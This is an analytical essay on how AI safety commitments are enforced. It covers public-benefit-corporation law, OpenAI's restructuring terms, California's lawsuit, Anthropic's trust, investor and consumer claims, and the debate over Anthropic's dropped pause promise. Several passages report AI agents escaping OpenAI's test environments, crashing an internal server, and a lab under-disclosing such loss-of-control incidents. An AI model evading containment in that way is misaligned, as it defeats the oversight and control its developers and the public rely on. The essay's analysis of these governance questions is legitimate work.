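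### Where the comparison with safety frameworks fails

Like a self-judged "must" in a safety framework, Section 365 uses a firm verb but leaves the main judgement to the people it binds, and few outsiders can enforce it. The two also differ, and not all of the differences favour the statute.

A company can rewrite its framework whenever its leaders agree, but section 365 is a statute, which a board can't amend. A Delaware PBC can give up its status by amending its certificate, which by default requires approval from the board and the holders of a majority of the shares. Companies do give up benefit-corporation status, as xAI did after a brief time. Still, a shareholder vote is slower and more public than revising a policy.

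Shareholders can also get evidence about a board's decisions that outsiders can't get about how a company applies its safety framework. When OpenAI decided that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra were sufficient, the public had only the company's own account. A shareholder with a proper purpose may be able to see what a PBC's board read before a decision and use it as evidence in court. A false entry in the board's minutes would be far riskier for a director than an optimistic sentence in a system card.

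On substance, though, frameworks are much stricter. Section 365 doesn't mention a danger, a threshold or an act. After the Hugging Face attack, critics could point to OpenAI's halt clause and argue that the company should have stopped, but the PBC statute has no comparable wording for them to cite. (OpenAI accepted a stricter rule for its directors' safety decisions in its agreement with the state attorneys general, but that rule isn't part of the PBC statute.)

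The statute and the safety frameworks are also loosely worded for different reasons. Delaware's legislators wanted to free directors from a duty to put shareholders first, and a vague duty with a broad safe harbour does that well. The statute shouldn't be judged by whether it stops dangerous releases. A safety framework is supposed to reassure the public that the company will stop, so the same looseness in a pause clause defeats that purpose.

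A company that wanted a binding safety duty could write one into its certificate. Section 365(c) allows a certificate to treat a failure to balance as bad faith, which would expose directors to damages. In *McRitchie*, Laster explained that an ordinary corporation's certificate can also limit the company's purpose or its directors' powers, and that a court can declare an act outside those limits void. A certificate could, for example, deny the company the power to release a model above a stated threshold until an independent evaluator has approved the safeguards.

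Directors couldn't remove that sentence on their own, and a shareholder who sued to enforce it probably wouldn't have to meet the 2% threshold, since the suit would be about the company's powers and not about how directors balanced competing interests. But technical thresholds go out of date, and each revision would need a shareholder vote. Anthropic has already revised its threshold for automated AI research twice. A certificate could avoid this problem by fixing only the main rule and who judges it, and leaving the technical thresholds to the framework.

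## Who else can hold a company to its safety commitments?

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation contains a safety rule that its directors can't drop on their own. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the rule as a condition of letting the company restructure in October 2025, and they can now do more than anyone else outside OpenAI to enforce its promises. Anthropic was never a charity, so it never had to make such an agreement. It relies on a trust that elects most of its board. Donors, investors and customers can also sue AI companies, but a broken safety promise is rarely enough by itself. They usually have to show a false statement of fact, a loss of their own, or both.

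### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

A nonprofit still controls OpenAI, and attorneys general supervise nonprofits. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general therefore represents the public, which has no claim under the benefit-corporation statute, but doesn't have to follow the public's instructions.

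The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI has three main terms on safety:

- On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors must "consider only the Mission". They may not consider the "pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
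- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The first term replaces the balancing requirement for safety decisions, so an OpenAI director can't weigh a danger to the public against next year's revenue, as a director of an ordinary PBC can. However, the term doesn't stop a director from arguing that revenue pays for the mission, or that OpenAI serves its mission by building artificial general intelligence before a careless rival does.

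The mission-only rule also binds only directors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, and more junior staff make many important safety decisions. Not For Private Gain gives examples from the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later the company resumed its hacking tests. If no director took part in those decisions, the rule didn't clearly apply to them.

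The committee's approval right could close this gap, but its scope is unclear. The memorandum describes it as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the public doesn't know what that practice was. OpenAI also hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Restructuring terms, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release? | The chief executive or a delegate | The safety committee has an approval right over safety and security actions |
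| What may they weigh? | The remaining risk, including how it compares with rivals' models | Directors may weigh only the mission |
| Who can stop a release? | The board "may reverse" a decision | The committee can halt it, even below the thresholds |
| When must OpenAI stop? | At Critical, until it has specified a safety standard | No stated trigger |
| Who can end or change the terms? | OpenAI's leadership | Neither side can end the California memorandum alone |
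| Who can enforce them? | Nobody outside, unless SB 53 covers the document | The attorneys general, in court |

The framework is more specific about danger, while the restructuring terms are firmer about who decides and for what reasons. In Hohfeld's terms, the committee has a power to halt a release but no express duty to use it. But the nonprofit's directors "shall" act to further the mission, so a committee that ignored a known danger might breach that broader duty. As of September 2026, OpenAI hadn't combined the two texts. Not For Private Gain pointed out that month that the framework still didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release below the thresholds.

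Delaware's terms are also firmer on OpenAI's Charter. California's memorandum clearly requires the company only to publish the Charter, but according to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, the company also commits to using the Charter's principles. Delaware's attorney general would therefore have a stronger case than California's if OpenAI left the Charter online but ignored its promise to step aside for a safer rival.

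### How the terms have worked

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments.

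The two boards overlap almost completely. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have one more director, besides Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, OpenAI met this condition about six weeks early by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. That left nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors on both boards. When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that, though he didn't say which models the committee had delayed or why.

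The attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. California can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major changes and meet the company's senior staff every quarter. The hardest part of a case would be proving the directors' motives, because a director who cared about the share price but spoke only of humanity would leave little evidence in the minutes.

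Officials can also decline to act. In May 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project, but the coalition could not force him to.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta sued OpenAI and its nonprofit parent on 16 November 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped.

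If a company tells customers that it follows a safety procedure and it doesn't, the state can challenge the statement as deceptive under the Unfair Competition Law, even if no law requires the procedure. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money. SB 53, by contrast, excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

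Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. A defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The court orders could matter more than the money because they could require particular safeguards, even ones OpenAI never promised. The nuisance claim depends only on whether OpenAI's conduct endangers the public, not on any promise.

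The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to users. In October, federal consumer regulators demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

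### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, whom Anthropic describes as insulated from any financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors but carries no right to profits.

The power to appoint most of a board doesn't always provide a majority of its votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that in October 2026, shortly before the company went public, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant. Its three directors could therefore only tie with the other three, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie.

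The trust's other powers are narrower:

| The trust's role | Subject |
|---|---|
| Decides | Who fills its board seats, and when to remove those directors |
| Must approve | Risk Reports in which marginal risk plays a major role in going ahead; the outside reviewers of Risk Reports |
| May request | Outside reviews |
| Is consulted | Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Advises | How to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks |

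*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it can do so directly only when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. For an ordinary release, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to object, or replace them with people who would, and that could take longer than the release. The trust's directors also have the same duty to balance as the rest of the board.

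Anthropic's seven co-founders have a separate source of power. They own a company that holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public. Those matters include electing the directors that the trust doesn't choose. Outside investors can't outvote the founders on them, whether they want management to be more cautious or less.

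It is harder to establish who can change the trust because the trust agreement isn't public. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

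If he is right, the people who can override Anthropic's independent check work there or founded it, and many own its shares. Some of those employees work on safety and might resist weakening the trust. But no public official has to be notified of a change, whereas California's attorney general must be notified before OpenAI's nonprofit agrees to give up control. The public can't enforce the trust's duties either. Anthropic gives that right to itself and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough.

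### What private plaintiffs must show

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Main difficulty with a safety promise |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A definite promise, given in exchange for something, and a breach | The public gives nothing in exchange |
| Charitable trust | A gift for a specific purpose, misuse of it, and a right to sue | Usually only an attorney general, a trustee or a donor can sue |
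| False offering documents | A false or misleading statement that mattered to buyers of the shares | Broad commitments aren't statements of fact |
| Securities fraud | A false or misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly, that caused a loss | The plaintiff must also prove the company's state of mind |
| California consumer law | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice that cost the plaintiff money or property | Most people at risk haven't lost anything yet |
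| Antitrust | An agreement between competitors that restrained trade and harmed the plaintiff | The claim punishes joint caution |

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI at least began to test the first two claims. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had promised to run it as a charity for the public's benefit and had then turned it into a business. He was far better placed to sue than a member of the public, because he had given money and could point to emails about what the money was for.

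Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's case continued. She considered it a toss-up whether the emails had created a binding obligation. When the case went to trial in spring 2026, Musk was no longer relying on a contract. His remaining claims were that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched itself and its leaders.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 because an advisory jury found that he had missed the legal deadlines for suing, and the judge accepted that finding. Musk needed to show that he couldn't reasonably have discovered the alleged breach more than three years before he sued, but OpenAI had openly created a for-profit arm in 2019. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI's founding promises were binding.

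A donor with clearer written terms who sued promptly might do better, but few people have given an AI company money for a stated purpose. Most of these companies' money now comes from investors and customers, whose contracts generally promise shares or a service. A large customer could ask a company to put its safety framework into their contract, and could then enforce it like any other term. The trial did produce useful evidence, including Kolter's account of the two delayed models.

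### When a safety statement misleads investors

Investors can sue over false statements, but courts distinguish between a company's ideals and its claims of fact. The leading case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, is *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had promoted the company's ethics code. He resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken it, partly by submitting false expense reports. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued for securities fraud.

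The court dismissed the case. It held that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational" and sets out how people should behave without implying that they always do. Regulators also expected listed companies to publish such codes, so a different rule would have made almost any executive's misconduct a fraud on investors. A court would probably treat a safety framework that says a company is "committed to" responsible development the same way.

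The *Hewlett-Packard* defence wouldn't help a company that misstated a specific fact, for example by telling investors, "Outside experts tested every model we released this year," when they had tested only three out of five. Context can also make vague statements grounds for a lawsuit. In 2015 a federal judge in New York allowed investors to sue the Brazilian oil company Petrobras partly over statements about its ethics, because the company had used them to reassure the market during a corruption scandal.

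On the cover of its share-offering documents, Anthropic describes its structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety, a claim that is hard to prove false. It also tells investors that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. If a secret agreement prevented the trust from doing this, investors could cite a specific false statement.

The documents also show why "may" can be risky. Before its shares began trading, Anthropic replaced its warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated AI research with a statement that it had met it. If Anthropic had already determined that it met the threshold but kept "may" in the final version, investors could have argued that it had described a known fact as a possibility. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument against Facebook in 2023. Investors alleged that when Facebook warned that misuse of its users' data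 could harm its business, it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data.

Buyers in a public offering also don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them if the offering documents contain a material falsehood. A statute protects many corporate forecasts from securities suits, but not those made in an initial public offering. Buyers can recover damages only if they lost money. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November. A buyer at the offer price therefore had nothing to recover that day. If the price fell to $60 because a hidden safety failure came to light, the same buyer could claim up to $23 a share.

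Securities law protects investors, not the public, so it can also discourage firm promises. A company may be sued if it tells investors it "will pause" and doesn't, or if it rules out a pause and then pauses. The legally safest wording is "we may pause", as long as the company hasn't already decided whether to pause.

### Consumers who want AI to stop, and consumers who don't

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

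Unlike Bonta, who quotes OpenAI's assurances to show that it misled people, the nonprofits quote the companies' own warnings to show that the companies know their work is dangerous. These warnings aren't promises that the companies could have broken, so the nonprofits have to persuade the court that building such dangerous models is itself unfair.

Private plaintiffs also need standing. Since 2004, those suing under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided it doesn't do so just to prepare a lawsuit. Public Citizen could argue that AI companies forced it to divert staff time in this way. But even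 if a court agrees, it may be reluctant to stop a whole industry under a general law when legislatures have passed narrower rules for AI.

The chatbot subscribers who had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in September, by contrast, objected to an alleged agreement to slow down. To win, they must show that the companies actually agreed, since competitors may reach the same conclusion independently. The September statements are weak evidence of an agreement because they set no dates or limits. Firmer promises would have been more useful for safety but would also have strengthened the subscribers' case.

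Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good. AI companies could say that they want to set safety standards, not avoid competition. This defence is stronger if they agree on tests than if they agree on how fast to work. Their legal risk is lowest if they jointly ask the government to impose a slower pace, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

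### Employees who report a breach

Most of these claims depend on information that only employees have. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting safety concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports one. It protects safety staff who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An older California law protects employees in any job, but generally only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken the law.

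Federal law also protects employees who report that a company is misleading investors. At listed companies, this protection covers employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, so Anthropic's staff gained it when the company went public. OpenAI is still private, so its staff generally have to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to get similar protection. The commission also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it, and can reward informants whose information leads to large penalties.

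These laws are poorly suited to protecting employees who report an ordinary breach of a voluntary policy. Suppose a product engineer at OpenAI learns that the chief executive released a model over the safety group's objection. SB 53's special protection may not apply, because handling safety risks isn't the engineer's job. The older law may not apply either, because the Preparedness Framework lets the chief executive reject the group's advice. The engineer would have a stronger claim to protection if OpenAI had also told the public that the group approved the release, because that would be a false statement.

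## Would stricter wording work better than discretion?

Stricter wording works better than discretion if someone outside the company judges when it applies, or if the company can't quickly rewrite it. Without either condition, staff may still prepare more because of a firm promise, and the company loses some trust if it breaks the promise. But the promise probably won't stop the company from building a model that its leaders want to build.

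The most detailed arguments on both sides concern Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defended it at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Some of his critics agree that the old promise was unworkable.

### Would a lone pause help?

Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company could easily backfire. Some developers close behind the leaders would see it as "an opportunity rather than a warning" and would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise said stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were racing ahead.

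A pause might still be useful as a warning. GovAI argued that a pause would credibly signal danger and could prompt governments to act, whereas a report that admits a high risk but justifies the release anyway would not get the same reaction.

Karnofsky replies that the warning would come too early. A developer may become unable to show that its model is safe long before it can show anyone else that the model is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and despite a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk of weapons misuse was high. He thinks a company that stopped during this period would look "deluded and over-alarmist". He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.

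This is a good argument against a promise to stop at the first sign of danger. But a company that makes it should also work hard for joint action, since it believes only joint action can help. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026), argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who takes on the building of superintelligence must "do everything in your power" to change the circumstances that seem to require it. GovAI similarly concluded that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, the company should have been lobbying more for strong rules.

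### Costly triggers and honest findings

Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model was found to have crossed the next threshold, the company was generally understood to need protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the threshold within two years. Everyone who assessed a model therefore knew that concluding it had crossed the threshold could badly damage the company. Karnofsky expects Anthropic's Risk Reports to be more honest now that they don't have such drastic consequences.

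His critics reply that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep, since a company doesn't need a promise to do what is easy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. Removing the consequence relieves the pressure on the assessment but also removes the protection the assessment was supposed to trigger. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

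A company could relieve the same pressure by giving the assessment to someone who loses nothing if the model is over the threshold. Karnofsky supports outside review but was reluctant to require it early, because reviewers would see secrets and speak with authority, and Anthropic would have little recourse against an unreasonable one. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, since many candidates are nonprofits that might receive donations from Anthropic's staff. Despite these difficulties, evaluators embedded in the company had begun work by November 2026, according to Amodei.

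### Rules, standards and lists that age

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave a widely used account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule settles in advance what people must do, such as driving no faster than 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves the details to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules take more work to write, because the drafters must decide beforehand which speed is safe. Standards take more work to apply, because drivers have to guess what is allowed and courts must examine each case. Rules therefore tend to work better for situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards for situations that are rare and varied.

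On that test, standards seem better suited to frontier AI, because there are few frontier models and a new one may be dangerous in a way nobody had listed. Karnofsky gives the example of Anthropic's old policy, which led the company to concentrate its security work on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have made it harder to attack in general. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that it was extremely hard to set sensible, precise thresholds years in advance.

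But under Kaplow's standard, a judge decides whether a driver was going too fast, whereas a company that promises "sufficient" safeguards usually decides for itself whether they are sufficient. Vague wording therefore weakens a company's framework much more than it weakens a law. If AI changes too fast for fixed rules, that is also a reason to find an outside judge.

A framework can combine strict wording and discretion. Karnofsky accepts specific lists of safeguards for dangers that developers understand fairly well, which he thinks now include the risks covered by ASL-3. A numerical limit can also make it possible to detect a breach that would go unnoticed under a discretionary standard, as happened with xAI's limit on dishonesty.

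### Candour and broken promises

GovAI described three options that Anthropic had in February. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on its competitor clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and openly explain why. GovAI preferred the last option because it considered candour about a company's constraints better than a promise the company won't keep.

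Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that announcing the change was better than silently breaking the promise later. But he argued that Anthropic was still accountable for the change because people had relied on the earlier text.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him before they sailed past the Sirens. Some also said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't withstand state-backed hackers. Habryka told them that this level of security was out of reach and that the company would change the requirement before having to meet it.

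Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher, had dismissed a critic by writing that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the change, he defended this as a description of the policy's conditions, not a prediction that Anthropic would never revise them.

The main defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise is that it had always reserved the right to revise its policy. But the exception in the first version was much narrower than the competitor clause in the second. According to GovAI, the earlier exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A reader of the 2023 text had good reason to think ordinary competition wouldn't release Anthropic from its promise. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave, and Thomas called the way he and other employees talked about the policy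 "pretty poor judgement".

The critics also think Anthropic benefited from the impression. If they are right, it kept some of those benefits after giving up the promise. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the company and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the promise had played some role in recruitment, but replied that the aim on regulation had been to get such commitments written into law.

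Habryka's account doesn't necessarily support stricter wording, though. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it. He wants the company to stop scaling up its models, but not because of a promise it made by mistake. His complaint is mostly about promising too much, which a company could also fix by promising less.

The distrust later spread well beyond people who follow safety policies closely. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers specifically cited the dropped commitments to pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24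 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

"Quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, which Anthropic announced and Karnofsky defended in public. The signatories also disagree about what should replace the old promise. Some want AI development to stop, while others want it to go as fast as possible. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic has lost trust, but it doesn't show that a stricter clause would have worked.

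### What makes a promise credible?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain from limiting their own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so the enemy has to believe it will fight. Similarly, Schelling noted that companies benefit from the right to be sued because it allows others to trust their promises. If a company publishes "we will pause" but can amend the sentence and can't be sued over it, the company can still back out.

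The company then mainly risks its reputation. Mowshowitz argued that public anger was the enforcement mechanism for Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without strongly presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. But if nobody minded the loosening itself, a company with a plausible argument could abandon any promise with little harm to its reputation, and its next promise would be less credible.

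Karnofsky does want some friction. He doesn't accept that Anthropic can revise its commitments at any time, because he began pushing for the new policy in February 2025 and needed a year of work to get it through. But nearly all of that friction came from inside the company, and outsiders can't count on it continuing.

A promise can also affect a company without binding it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for weapons-related requests better than they would have without the old policy. The work required help from many departments with other priorities, and the public goal made that help easier to get. The goal helped partly because it was ambitious but achievable. Staff felt much less urgency about the next level of safeguards because they couldn't see how to reach it.

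The new policy relies on a roadmap of achievable goals. Karnofsky expects that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will give staff a strong incentive to meet them. Mowshowitz thinks such goals are useful but provide little protection once a company decides it would rather do something else. Both could be right, since the roadmap may lead to more safety work but do less to stop a release.

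### A game between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to pause or race for a year. A is fairly careful, so it adds 4 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe if it races, while B adds 6. Each company adds 1 point if it pauses.

The table gives each company's payoffs, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. A most wants a joint pause. B could be any of three types:

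| Outcome | Total risk | A's payoff | Cautious B | Tempted B | Determined B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only A pauses | 7% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only B pauses | 5% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 10% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A cautious B, like A, most wants a joint pause. A tempted B would like to race while A pauses but prefers a joint pause to a joint race, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma does. A determined B prefers racing even to a joint pause.

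In a unilateral pause, A pauses whatever B does. A cautious B then pauses too, because pausing is worth 4 to it and racing alone is worth 3, so the risk falls to 2%. A tempted or determined B races. The risk is then 7%, compared with 10% if both race, provided A's pause doesn't make B more dangerous. If B hires A's researchers, speeds up and adds 10 points instead of 6, the risk rises to 11%. A's pause removes 3 points, so it increases the overall risk if B's contribution rises by more than 3. Anthropic and its critics disagree largely about the size of that rise.

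Under a conditional pause, A promises to pause if B does and to race if B races. This works with a cautious B. It also works with a tempted B, which can no longer race alone and so chooses a joint pause worth 3 over a joint race worth 2. A determined B still races, and the risk stays at 10%. The promise depends on A being able to see what B is doing. If B can race in secret, a tempted B will pretend to pause, and A will pause alone.

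If a regulator orders both companies to pause, the risk falls to 2% with any type of B, provided that the regulator can detect cheating and the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. A tempted B would gain 1 point by racing alone instead of joining the pause, and a determined B would gain 2, so a small fine might stop a tempted B but not a determined one.

Karnofsky doesn't think today's race is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a company that would exploit a rival's pause might still accept a joint one, so this alone doesn't rule out a conditional promise. His argument is much stronger if the rivals would reject even a joint pause. The heads of three rival companies supported a slower pace in September 2026, which is weak evidence that at least some of them would accept one.

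The game also shows why the default matters. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two policies could lead to the same result. But if A can't tell what B is doing, A stays cautious under the old default and can race under the new one. Karnofsky deliberately rejected a promise to pause even when good evidence about competitors is lacking, because it could force a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

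### Designs between a promise and full discretion

A company can limit its discretion without trying to foresee every case. Three designs answer different parts of the dispute:

| Design | Example | Problem it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain or comply | "Above threshold X, we will pause or publish our reasons before going ahead." | A fixed rule may turn out to be wrong | The company publishes a vague, standard explanation |
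| Outside judge | "An independent evaluator will decide whether the model is above threshold X." | The company has a reason to find that it isn't | The evaluator depends on the company for money or access |
| Delayed amendment | "Any change that weakens this policy takes effect after 90 days." | The company can rewrite a duty just before it applies | The company first removes the delay |

British listed companies have worked under a "comply or explain" corporate governance code since the 1990s. For an AI company, an explanation is most useful if the company must publish it before the release and answer set questions, such as what an outside evaluator found and what a delay would have achieved. This design keeps the flexibility that Karnofsky wants, since the company can still depart from an outdated rule. It also relies on a public reaction, which GovAI doubts would be as strong as the reaction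 to a pause.

A mandatory delay before policy amendments take effect would have mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. With a 90-day delay, the older standard would still have applied on the release date, and the company would have had to meet it, hold the model back or openly break its policy. The delay should apply only to changes that weaken protection, so that the company can tighten its rules immediately. It should also apply to removing the delay clause itself, so that the company can't avoid the delay by deleting the clause first.

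An outside evaluator does the most to address Karnofsky's worry about distorted findings. The evaluator could decide only whether the model had crossed the threshold, leaving the company to choose between pausing and explaining. The company could no longer avoid that choice by deciding for itself that the model was below the threshold. Combined with a delay on amendments, this is probably the strongest commitment a company can make alone without promising a pause it may later regret.

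GovAI suggested simpler duties that Anthropic could have accepted, including minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Outsiders could check compliance fairly easily if the company published the figures and the votes. These duties wouldn't stop a dangerous release by themselves, but they don't require anyone to predict what future models will be able to do.

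### Amodei's proposal

The rules that Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 would bind every frontier developer in the United States, so a careful company wouldn't have to slow down alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main provisions:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
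- Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it.

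The power to block is a standard, but someone outside the company would apply it, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. The waiting period is closer to a rule. Officials would still have to decide which models count as much more capable, but after that they would only have to check whether enough days had passed.

Amodei also wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave existing liability for harm in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both. These provisions would stop a weak federal law from replacing stronger protections in state law or existing liability rules.

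Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the assessments, tests and embedded evaluators. He expects disputes over how to judge risk, but he also supports the power to block because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the public's interests accurately. Still, he would rather cap the computing power companies can use for AI research than rely on case-by-case judgements about safety. In Kaplow's terms, he prefers a rule because nobody yet knows how to apply the standard well.

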